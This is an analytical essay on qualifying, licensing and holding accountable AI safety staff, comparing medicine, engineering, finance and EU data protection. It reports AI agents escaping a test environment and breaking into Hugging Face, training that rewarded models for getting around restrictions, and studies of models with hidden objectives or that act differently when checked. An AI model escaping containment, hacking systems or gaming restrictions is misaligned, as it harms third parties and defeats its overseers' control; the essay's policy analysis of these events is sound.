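A rule that only a qualified person may sign a system card would need criteria for who is qualified. Doctors and engineers can show a degree, an examination and years of supervised practice, while the evidence for safety staff is usually a fellowship, some papers and their having been hired. Whether they could have a more formal qualification depends partly on whether their work is settled enough to test people on.

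### What a qualification must rest on

A qualification needs a defined scope of work, so that employers and the public know what its holder can do. It also needs a body of knowledge that most practitioners accept and an examination that predicts how well people will do the job.

Medical researchers have sometimes tested whether exam scores predict later complaints. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007), followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's clinical skills examination in the 1990s. Doctors who scored low on communicating with patients later received more complaints. Such a study needs thousands of candidates, years of follow-up and a public body that records complaints. The AI safety field has perhaps 1,100 people and no such body.

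The scope of the work is only partly defined. Groves and colleagues found that people in AI assurance disagreed about what counts as an audit. Interviewees from financial services thought the word had a precise regulatory meaning and disliked its casual use, while others found it useful for explaining their services to clients. Some tasks in frontier model safety are clearer, such as measuring whether a model can take over a computer network. But the person who does that may have little in common with one who studies a model's internal workings, so a single qualification in "AI safety" would give little information about what its holder can do.

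The body of knowledge is even less settled. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. An evaluator who qualified on chatbots might have to relearn most of the job within a few years. Statistics, experimental design and computer security should stay useful for longer, as should the habit of asking whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the tester set it up badly. An examination could cover these without going out of date at once, but it would test general scientific skill more than expertise in AI safety.

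A practical test might do better than a written one because it would be closer to the work itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model. Examiners could use the same method, because they would know the right answer in advance and could make new models when the old answers leaked. However, people who are good at finding planted faults may still miss natural ones, and nobody has yet shown that skill at one predicts skill at the other.

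### How people enter now

Many technical staff come from doctoral programmes in machine learning or a related science. A doctorate teaches people to run experiments and defend them, but it takes years, and examiners rarely ask about dangerous capabilities. Shorter courses have also emerged. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs introductory online courses that take about a working week of study. ARENA, a programme of around five weeks in London, teaches the programming that safety research requires.

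Fellowships come closest to professional training. MATS, which began as a scheme for alignment scholars in Berkeley, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for about three months of full-time work. For the summer of 2026 it planned places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest intake until then. The 120 fellows would equal a fifth of the technical safety workforce, which the 2025 count put at 600. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its past fellows now work in AI safety, but this does not show that it made them better researchers, since people who win a competitive place would often have found a job anyway.

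Some employers run their own schemes. Anthropic reported that about 40 per cent of the first group in its fellowship, who started in 2025, later joined the company full-time. An employer can probably learn more about a candidate from a trial of several months than from any examination, but outsiders learn very little, because the company sets the task, judges the result and has no duty to explain why it turned someone down. If a few programmes supply a large share of new staff, their mentors already partly control entry to the field, without the published standards or right of appeal that a licensing board would have to provide.

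These routes suit people in their twenties better than people in their forties. A senior engineer with a family may not be able to leave a job and move to another city for three months on a stipend. Yet the field needs people with experience. MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) and found demand for research managers as well as researchers. Banks have long employed people to test the models that other departments build. An interviewee in the study by Groves and colleagues had worked with data scientists from finance and found their methods useful on AI systems in other fields.

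Mid-career recruits may also find it easier to tell a manager that a result must go into the report, since they have had such arguments before and usually have another career to return to. Little direct evidence supports this, and experience can also mislead. Someone who spent twenty years on machines that fail in known ways may underestimate one that behaves differently when it detects a test. A paid secondment or a part-time course could show inexpensively who adapts. Trying this is more worthwhile because the field is short of staff from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

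### Certificates in modules

Several bodies already certify people in AI auditing or governance, including ForHumanity, the training company BABL AI and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which drew on its experience with data protection officers. Nearly all the 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought certification or accreditation would help. They also agreed that one person is unlikely to have deep technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, so a team should combine them. This is a problem for individual certificates, because a team's competence depends partly on how well its members, such as a lawyer and a statistician, understand each other.

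Many interviewees thought their own organisation should issue the certificates. They also disagreed about standards. Some thought an imperfect standard was a start, while others feared it would turn assurance into a box-ticking exercise. An auditor complained that companies could comply with parts of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, by doing either very little or an enormous amount. New York City's law on hiring software divided them in the same way. It requires independent bias audits that use a particular measure, which does not show whether the software picks good candidates.

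Experienced people may not bother with a certificate. One interviewee said that plenty of people "in the trenches" already had the expertise. Groves and colleagues noted that if only newcomers hold a certificate, it may come to signal inexperience. Clients may also be unable to tell a demanding certificate from one that requires little.

They recommended modular tracks. A person might qualify in technical testing, risk management or legal evaluation and add modules later, as privacy specialists do when they take an extra certificate in health care. One interviewee also suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced staff. Certificates could expire, as they do for toxicologists, who must recertify every five years. In frontier AI, a five-year certificate would be nearly useless by the end, so modules on methods would need renewing every year or so, while those on statistics could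 last longer.

Modules suit the work better than a general certificate, but they divide a small field. If 600 technical staff chose among six tracks and half of them took part, each examination would have about 50 candidates in total. After the first year, too few candidates might remain to pay for new questions or to establish whether the test predicts anything. Safety staff could reduce this problem by sharing modules with computer security and financial model testing, and writing their own only for tasks that no other occupation does.

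### Sharma's licensed profession

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for going beyond certificates. Her 2025 law review article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposed that nobody should build commercial AI products without a licence. It opens with the AI tools rushed out for COVID-19. Developers built, tested and deployed one within four weeks, and a review of 62 models for diagnosis or prognosis found none fit for clinical use. She argued that in a licensed profession such basic errors would be malpractice, and engineers would hesitate to sell the tools to hospitals.

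The process she described starts with degrees that require study of safety, security and ethics. Universities already teach AI in broadly similar ways, but few make these subjects compulsory. Congress would then create a federal licensing board, because AI products cross state lines too easily for the state-by-state system that governs doctors. The board would include practitioners and members of the public. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier sketch, instead proposed a licensing body made up only of AI engineers, which either the states or the federal government could set up.

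The board would first decide who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma was sure that training a model should count, but left the board to decide whether compiling the data or testing the model should. The board could create different levels of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do some work once reserved for doctors. The board and the professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards. Her example was the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, trying out draft criteria and taking public comment.

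Finally, the profession would discipline its own members. Colleagues or the public could complain about an engineer to the board, which would investigate, hold hearings and allow appeals. Penalties would range from compulsory training and fines to suspension or loss of the licence. An injured person could also sue an engineer for malpractice. Courts have generally rejected such claims in computing because the field has no licence or enforceable code.

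Sharma wrote about AI engineers in general, and her scheme could miss many safety staff. She would exempt people in research labs because, she argues, they are not building for the public, just as a doctor who studies a treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Frontier developers do not separate research from products so clearly. A model can do harm before its developer sells it, and an evaluator told Groves and colleagues that the most serious capabilities are a concern during internal development too. The exemption would therefore leave some of the most dangerous work unlicensed. If the board also decided that testing isn't engineering, people who test models would not need the licence required of those who build them.

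Her answer to the pace of change is also incomplete. Like Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, she expected a profession to update its rules faster than a legislature, which is plausible, but the psychiatrists' six years are a long time in this field. Six years before October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-3 was a few months old, and hardly anyone was testing whether language models could break into networks. A board could issue short interim standards instead, but they would lack the thoroughness she admired.

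In a Fordham interview by Gosier, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (7 October 2026), Sharma said that she had not expected "rogue AI" to arrive so soon. She repeated her call for a licensed profession with an association that sets standards, investigates and disciplines its members, and also protects them, so that an engineer could dissent without having to resign. But she now put less weight on legislation. She said professionalisation is "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses", and that it should grow from engineers who meet freely and share what they know. This is closer to what safety staff could do now, but sharing is difficult because their most useful knowledge is often their employers' secret.

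### The licence that software engineers did not want

Software engineers have tried licensing before. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline. There was no examination in the subject, so the board at first licensed people with long experience. Donald Bagert, a professor at Texas Tech University, was the first person it licensed in the discipline.

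The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were then working together on a guide to software engineering's body of knowledge, and Texas wanted help deciding what an examination should cover. In 1999 the ACM's Council said that licensing software engineers was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. The next year the ACM withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing. It objected partly because the field was too immature for anyone to say which practices made software safe. It also thought that a system designed for civil engineers did not match how people make software, and that a licence would give the public a false assurance of competence.

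A separate ACM panel, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, considered software on which lives depend, where the case for licensing was strongest. Knight and Leveson still opposed licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). One practical problem was that candidates for an American engineering licence normally first take a general examination covering subjects such as statics and thermodynamics, which many excellent programmers have never studied.

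The IEEE side continued to pursue licensing. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the American licensing examinations, introduced one in software engineering in 2013 after ten state boards asked for it. When NCEES announced in 2018 that it would end the examination, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings. The last sitting took place in April 2019. NCEES reviews an examination's future when two consecutive sittings together draw fewer than 50 first-time candidates, and the software engineering examination never drew close to a sustainable number.

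Software engineers had little reason to take the licensing examination. Most worked for companies whose products fell under the industrial exemption, so they needed no licence, and few employers asked for one. Candidates also usually needed several years of experience under licensed engineers, who were rare in software.

Enforcing licensing rules can also go wrong. In Alberta, the engineers' regulator tried to stop technology companies from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". The companies complained that this made it harder to recruit, and in 2023 the province changed the law to let unlicensed staff use the title. The dispute was about job titles and did little to improve the quality of software.

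The ACM's objections apply at least as strongly to AI safety, because the field's body of knowledge is younger and its methods change faster. The failure of the software examination also suggests that a test of competence attracts candidates when passing it lets them do something they otherwise could not. If a law or a large customer required a qualified signature on every system card, developers would send people to take the test, however small the field. Without such a requirement, an AI safety licence would probably fail as the software examination did.

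### What licensing does to quality, price and entry

Economists usually study licensing by comparing American states with different rules for the same occupation, and they find fairly consistently that it reduces entry. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), estimated that licensing reduces the supply of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. Applied crudely to the 1,100 people in AI safety, that estimate implies a loss of about 190 to 300.

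Prices tend to rise as well. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), a White House review, found higher prices under stricter licensing in 9 of 11 studies, but better quality in only 2 of 12. In one of the best-known studies, *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with strict licensing had no healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online platform for home repairs. They found that customers cared far more about reviews and prices than about licences, and that stricter rules brought higher prices without more satisfied customers.

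Licensing has sometimes worked. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Evan Soltas found mixed effects across many occupations. Customers value the work of licensed occupations more, which offsets about 80 per cent of the higher price, but workers and customers together are still worse off.

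Sharma replied to critics of licensing by quoting two scholars who consider the critics' case "not sufficiently theorized, justified, or empirically grounded". That is too dismissive of the findings on price and entry. Her reply is stronger on quality, because most of the studies measure something a customer would notice. A licence for safety staff would aim to protect strangers from a rare disaster, and neither customer reviews nor routine check-ups would show whether it did. The nearest comparison is midwifery, where licensing reduced deaths. But deaths in childbirth were common enough to count, and midwives had known ways to prevent some of them, such as washing their hands.

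Licensing would also burden some organisations more than others. A frontier developer could easily pay higher salaries, but non-profit evaluators and government institutes, which are the most independent organisations, might have to run fewer tests. Until an examination can identify better evaluators, a general licence would bring a fairly certain loss of people and only a speculative gain in quality. Requiring a licence for just one task, such as signing the system card, would exclude far fewer people, because everyone else on the team could keep working without one.

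### Britain's roadmap and California's register

In September 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the assurance process and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. The department preferred certifying professionals but judged that the field was not ready. To prepare for certification, it planned to convene a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors need from companies. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of funding planned for spring 2026.

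This order of work is sensible given what happened to the software examination, but it relies on the market to create demand. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that Britain had more than 500 companies offering AI assurance and about 80 that specialised in it. People can still enter the field without a qualification.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as two tiers. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be on a state register. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

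Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. Each report must state the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the auditor must sign and date a statement of compliance. Members of the public can report misconduct (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing.

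AB 1405 requires auditors to have a licence, in the sense used here, because their work is illegal without permission. But having permission is not evidence of much skill. Applicants must list any certifications they hold and describe their procedures, and the official digest of the law mentions no degree, examination or period of experience. In that respect, the law regulates auditors' independence and honesty more than their competence.

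SB 813 covers competence only for those who volunteer. A state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The legislature weakened the bill considerably. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version under which a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors. Neither provision is in the final law, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm.

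Losing the presumption was probably good for injured people, who might otherwise have faced a developer certified by an assessor it had chosen. But the change also removed developers' strongest reason to hire an assessor, and neither law requires an audit, according to Mondaq. Some demand may come from another new law, SB 1119. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the law requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. This work will require knowledge of children more than of frontier models.

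Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. The register is to open during 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. By 16 November 2026, the agency must also advise the governor on stationing verification organisations inside frontier developers, having them check the developers' safety reports, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models. If the state adopted the first two ideas, outside assessors would have regular access to developers and a reason to hire many more people, but in-house staff, who write the reports, would still need no qualification.

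### Who would write the rules

Licensing boards have often served the interests of the people they license. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board can be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. Sharma cited the case as evidence that the government can restrain a board that abuses its power, but the ruling concerned a state board and may not apply to the federal board she wants. Her other safeguards are more useful. She would appoint lay members with an interest in enforcement, fund the board properly, publish its disciplinary work and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

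She also argued that licensing people would weaken the big companies, since engineers could take their licences with them and start competing firms. This is true of dentists, who need a room and some equipment, but a safety researcher who leaves a frontier developer loses access to its models.

In AI safety, the incumbents include companies as well as practitioners. Few people outside the frontier developers know enough to write an examination on their models, and many of those who do depend on the developers for access or contracts. One interviewee feared that European audit rules had already left one market to the four largest accounting firms because nobody else could meet the requirements. California's law exempts accountants in good standing from some of its reporting and independence rules because their own board already oversees them. Cost could also exclude small auditors. In 2025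 the state agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 auditors had to cover even the lower figure through fees, each would pay $50,000 a year.

KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California laws. Their support does not show regulatory capture, because companies may want outside checks for good reasons and the industry was not united. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software firms, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. But developers can decline the audits, which makes the audits easy for them to support.

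Frontier developers might prefer an examination that is too easy, although the usual worry is that incumbents will make entry too hard. Developers employ many of the candidates, and an easy examination would let them advertise a fully certified safety team. The public might trust that certification. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly thought that AI tools already needed certification before going on sale.

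Safety staff could guard against this before any legislature acts. Examiners from computer security, statistics and accident investigation could outnumber those from frontier developers, and a funder that does not sell models could pay for the certification test. The examiners could plant faults in a model, let anyone try to find them, including people who never won a fellowship, and publish each employer's pass rate. A few years later, they could check whether the people who passed had found more real faults than those who failed. If the people who passed had not, the examiners should withdraw the certificate.

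## Personal and organisational accountability

Anyone who signs a system card should expect to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong, but "answer for" can mean several things. People are answerable if they must explain what they did to someone entitled to an explanation, blameworthy if they did wrong and have no good excuse, and liable if a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay.

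Accountability, legal liability and blame can each exist without the others. The head of a hospital may have to explain a patient's death to an inquiry without having done anything wrong. Employers are generally liable for damage that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if they chose and trained those employees well. An evaluator who ignores an obvious warning deserves blame even if, by luck, no harm follows and nobody can sue.

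### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

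OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. It acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

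Many people contributed to this outcome. Some built the test environment, some set the rewards, some saw the behaviour in May, and others decided how many people would watch the alerts. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about government officials. If everyone supplies a small part of a decision, each can truthfully say that the outcome was not theirs. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and added that people often use the computer as a scapegoat. Talk of "rogue agents" makes this scapegoating easy because it implies that no person chose anything.

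The opposite danger is that the person nearest the failure takes the blame for decisions made above them. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a video, and found no basis for charging Uber. Federal investigators agreed that the driver was inattentive but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers.

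At OpenAI, the on-call staff are the obvious candidates for this role, because they made their decision on a known date and had a clear alternative. Whether they deserve blame depends on facts the company has not made public, such as whether anyone had told them about the behaviour in May, and whether they could stop an expensive test without a manager's approval.

### Four ways to make someone answer

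Older fields have dealt with both dangers in different ways. The table compares four of their mechanisms.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction | Protection for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | An injured person sues | A court, with expert witnesses | Damages, usually paid by an insurer or employer | No liability for a bad outcome if the work met the standard of care |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK finance) | A firm breaks a rule in a manager's area | The financial regulators, with appeal to a tribunal | Fine, ban or public censure | The regulator must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps |
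| Qualified Person (EU medicines) | Every batch, before release | The Qualified Person, under the medicines authority's supervision | Suspension, and penalties under national law | The company cannot lawfully release a batch without the certificate |
| Data protection officer (EU) | Any issue involving personal data | The company, after the officer's advice; the data protection authority if it breaks the law | Fine on the company | No instructions, and no dismissal or penalty for doing the job |

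### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. The standard is what a competent member of the profession would have done. In *Bolam* (1957), an English court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that judges may reject an expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

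In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these two liable, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, a company spokesperson objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic and Meta had indeed disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during tests. But under Hand's approach, a court could find that all three companies had been careless.

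In a malpractice suit over the July breach, experts from other developers would probably testify about whether a competent team would have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI would pay any damages for its employees' negligence. If the injured company also sued individuals, the on-call staff would be the easiest to identify. Malpractice liability therefore does little to prevent the crumple-zone problem, although insurance would cover most of the staff's costs.

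To adopt malpractice liability, an AI company would need a standard for judging its staff, such as a written rule on when to stop a test. It would also have to record who decided what and insure its employees. Courts would probably also want a recognised profession, as in Sharma's licensing proposal. Even then, the benefit is doubtful. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) and found that most showed no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

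### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission examined why so few senior bankers had faced penalties. It reported in 2013 that executives claimed either that they hadn't known about a problem or that they had shared the decision with everyone else. The commission called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

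The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, removes that defence by assigning responsibilities before anything goes wrong. A bank gives each important area to a named manager, whom the regulators approve in advance. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators identify the manager responsible for that area and examine what the manager did to prevent the breach. The regulators have to prove that those steps were not reasonable. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to put the burden of proof on managers.

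In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready. The regulators pursued the executive responsible for that area, not the engineers who carried out the move.

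Evidence on the regime's overall effect is limited. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 review, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour, but they may have answered more favourably because they were reporting to their own regulator. Penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean either that managers became more careful or that the cases are hard to prove.

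If the regime applied to OpenAI, regulators would focus on the executive responsible for keeping tests contained rather than the on-call staff. To penalise that executive, they would have to prove that he or she had failed to take reasonable steps, such as making sure that the right people heard about the behaviour in May, or that the staff on duty in June knew when to stop a test and had the authority to do it. An executive who had set up a sound system that someone then ignored would have a good defence.

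The regime would also require a clear handover when a manager leaves. On 11 July, before OpenAI knew about the breach, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The report does not link his departure to the test. At a British bank, the regulators would have known who took over each of his responsibilities and would have had to approve his successor.

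A frontier developer could publish a responsibilities map without waiting for a law. The map should cover training and internal testing as well as release, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and the model mainly responsible had never gone on sale. But a company cannot act as the outside authority that approves and bans managers, and no American regulator has that power over frontier developers.

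### The Qualified Person

An EU medicines manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the product's authorisation. The 2001 directive on medicines requires this person to have a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a similar subject and, normally, two years' practical experience with an authorised manufacturer. Qualified Persons also certify medicines for clinical trials, before a product reaches the market.

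EU guidance lets the Qualified Person rely on other people's work instead of repeating every test, provided that they have good grounds to trust the quality system that produced it. If something departs from the approved process, the manufacturer must investigate, and the Qualified Person takes the result into account before certifying the batch. The role concentrates responsibility in one person but also gives that person power, because the company cannot sell the batch until they sign. A manager can pressure or try to replace them, but the replacement must also be qualified and will bear the same risk.

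For an AI company, the closest equivalent to a batch would be a training or testing run, or a new version of a model. Before OpenAI's cyber test began, a Qualified Person would have certified that the environment was secure and that staff could stop the agents. The unauthorised internet access in May would have been a departure from the process, and no similar test could have gone ahead until somebody had explained it. The Qualified Person would have been accountable for the breach if they had known about it and signed anyway. If colleagues had hidden it, those colleagues and whoever ran the reporting system would have been responsible instead.

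The main obstacle is specifying what the person would certify. Chemists can test whether a tablet contains the right dose, but nobody can yet certify that a frontier model will behave safely, and a signature to that effect would mislead the public. A person could certify something narrower, such as that the company's security testers could find no route from the agents to the internet. To adopt the role, a developer would have to write such specifications for its riskiest runs and block computing power for them until someone qualified had signed. A law would have to stop the company from removing that block whenever it became inconvenient.

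### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies with the law and deals with the regulator. The organisation must consult the officer early, provide resources, and let the officer report directly to top management. It must not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it.

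The officer does not decide what the organisation does and is not personally liable for its breaches. If managers reject the officer's advice and break the law, the authority fines the organisation. The authority can also fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for interfering with the officer.

A data protection officer may have other duties, as long as they don't conflict with the role. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an officer may not also decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. The Belgian authority had already fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 in 2020 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. OpenAI's July reorganisation would be hard to justify under a similar rule. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving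 as part of company reorganization* that one executive would be in charge of both the research and the safety teams.

The protection is incomplete in practice. A 2023 survey by European authorities drew more than 17,000 replies, mostly from data protection officers. Most respondents said they received no instructions on how to do their work, but the authorities found that some officers had too few resources or had conflicting duties. An employer can also claim that it dismissed an officer for another reason.

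An independent safety officer at OpenAI would not have been accountable for the July breach, which is both the strength and the weakness of this mechanism. The officer could have warned executives in May, without fear for their job, that the test environment was failing, and the executives could not have claimed afterwards that nobody told them. But the officer could not have stopped the test. A developer could adopt most of this mechanism by contract, giving its head of safety direct access to the board, a fixed budget and a right to compensation if dismissed for their advice, protection that staff dismissed by OpenAI did not have.

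According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep their risk-management staff independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly. These requirements protect the risk-management function but give no named officer a right to keep the job.

### Signing for work that agents did

Under engineering law, an engineer may seal only work over which they had responsible charge, meaning that they personally controlled the work before signing it. It is misconduct to seal plans after only looking over the finished version.

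The collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people, shows how strictly boards can apply this rule. The steel fabricator had proposed changing the rods that held up the walkways, and the engineering firm approved the drawings without calculating whether the new connection could bear the load. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the plans. Gillum had relied on Duncan, but the courts still held Gillum responsible for the plans.

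If boards applied the same rule to AI safety work, staff would soon be unable to sign much of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In June it had reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. People still supervised the work that Claude led, but someone can supervise a project without controlling each decision in it.

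The number of actions alone makes detailed review impractical. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from five days of the July intrusion, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than seven working weeks. Human review can also be too slow. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is true, OpenAI's staff did not have responsible charge of that run in any useful sense.

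Other professionals sign for work they cannot fully check. Auditors test a sample of transactions, and Qualified Persons rely on a quality system. A safety researcher could sign for the limits on a group of agents, the sampling of their work and a recently tested stop mechanism. The signature would be meaningful because a person can control those things.

The comparison with auditing weakens if AI agents behave differently when they detect that they are being checked. Auditors also face deliberate concealment, but they can draw on law enforcement and a long record of past frauds. Using another AI system as the checker saves time, but it may miss the same errors as the first, particularly if the same company trained both. For now, a person can meaningfully certify that a run had specified controls and that named people reviewed a stated share of the results. Nobody should certify that the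 agents' work is correct if no person could check whether it was.

### The case for holding the organisation responsible

Many people would reject these signatures and hold the company responsible instead. The company sets the deadlines, decides how many people monitor the agents and keeps the profits. It can also afford to compensate a victim, which an evaluator usually can't. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible even when no member is fully to blame, because its procedures can turn individually reasonable contributions into an unreasonable decision.

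Personal penalties can also make the work more dangerous. People who expect punishment may hide mistakes, which is why aviation's "just culture" separates honest errors from recklessness. Experienced staff may refuse a job that carries heavy liability but little authority, leaving it to someone less cautious.

The legal response to the July breach has so far followed this view. Hours before the signing of a White House safety accord on 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it is "responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's own suit on 16 November against two OpenAI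 entities and no individuals. He blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested his allegations.

Shareholders pay the penalties imposed on a company, while the executives who made the decisions may lose nothing. The penalties can also be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could cost OpenAI far more by restricting how it tests its models. Fines under SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, also fall on the company. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

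Some officials do pursue executives. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harms from ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state named Altman personally and that the ten counts include negligence. The case, which does not concern the Hugging Face incident, shows that a prosecutor can try to hold a senior person accountable without any special regime. But without one, nobody knew in advance what Altman would have to answer for, so a court may take years to settle it.

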